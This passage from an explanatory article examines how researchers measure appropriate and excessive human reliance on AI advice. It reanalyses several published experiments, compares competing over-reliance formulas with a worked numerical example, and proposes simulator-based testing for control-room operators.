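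They applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations of the advice had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept. Telling those participants to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, but showing them which kinds of question it got wrong might have helped.

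In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by considering the participants' answers. Such an experiment can hardly show whether people combine their own judgement with an AI's. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, and others made their own first. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought people closer to the right level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI.

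Because the framework uses payoffs, it can count a missed emergency as a hundred times worse than a needless shutdown. It also assigns little loss to relying too much when the person and the aid are about equally good. But it allows only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, while a real operator could also reduce the reactor's load or send the technician. Discrimination loss can also have two causes, since a person may misjudge either the aid or herself.

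### From novices to control rooms

Researchers have not settled on one of these approaches. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments used the ordinary definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. It does not take into account what the person first thought. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. Two used the "dominance" view developed by Cabitza and colleagues, in which researchers assess whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision and also classify cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

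The choice of formula can change the over-reliance rate a great deal. Operator A accepted wrong advice in 16 of the 20 cases where the aid was wrong, which is a rate of 80 per cent on the traditional view. That includes 10 cases in which she had made the same mistake herself. Leaving those out, as Schemmer and colleagues do, gives 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 6 cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20 per cent. Two studies that report "over-reliance" may therefore not be comparable unless they also report the number of cases used to calculate it.

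The participants in the 22 experiments were mostly novices, and nearly half of the experiments set tasks that had little to do with their expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. In the wider survey by Eckhardt and colleagues, 47 of 71 studies recruited online crowdworkers and only nine recruited experts in the field. Novices are a reasonable choice for testing a formula, but their scores are weak evidence about professionals. An experienced operator makes fewer mistakes for the aid to correct, and she may know from the sound of a pump that the aid's diagnosis is wrong.

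Good industrial aids also make errors too rarely for these ratios to work well on the job. Suppose an aid diagnoses 20 faults a year and is right 95 per cent of the time. In five years it will be wrong about five times, and an operator who is right 80 per cent of the time alone will have had about four chances to keep a correct diagnosis when the aid is wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by making errors common. Schemmer and colleagues chose cases in which the AI was right half the time, and Matschak and colleagues set their AI to the same accuracy.

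A plant could get better evidence from a training simulator in which the AI gives a few wrong diagnoses among many correct ones over months of sessions. Operators could give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's in some sessions and see the AI's immediately in others, which would show whether answering first changes what they do. The plant would need to pool results across operators to have enough cases. It would also need to record what operators check as well as what they decide, because an operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis after finding it consistent with the only available gauge has a different problem from one who never looked.
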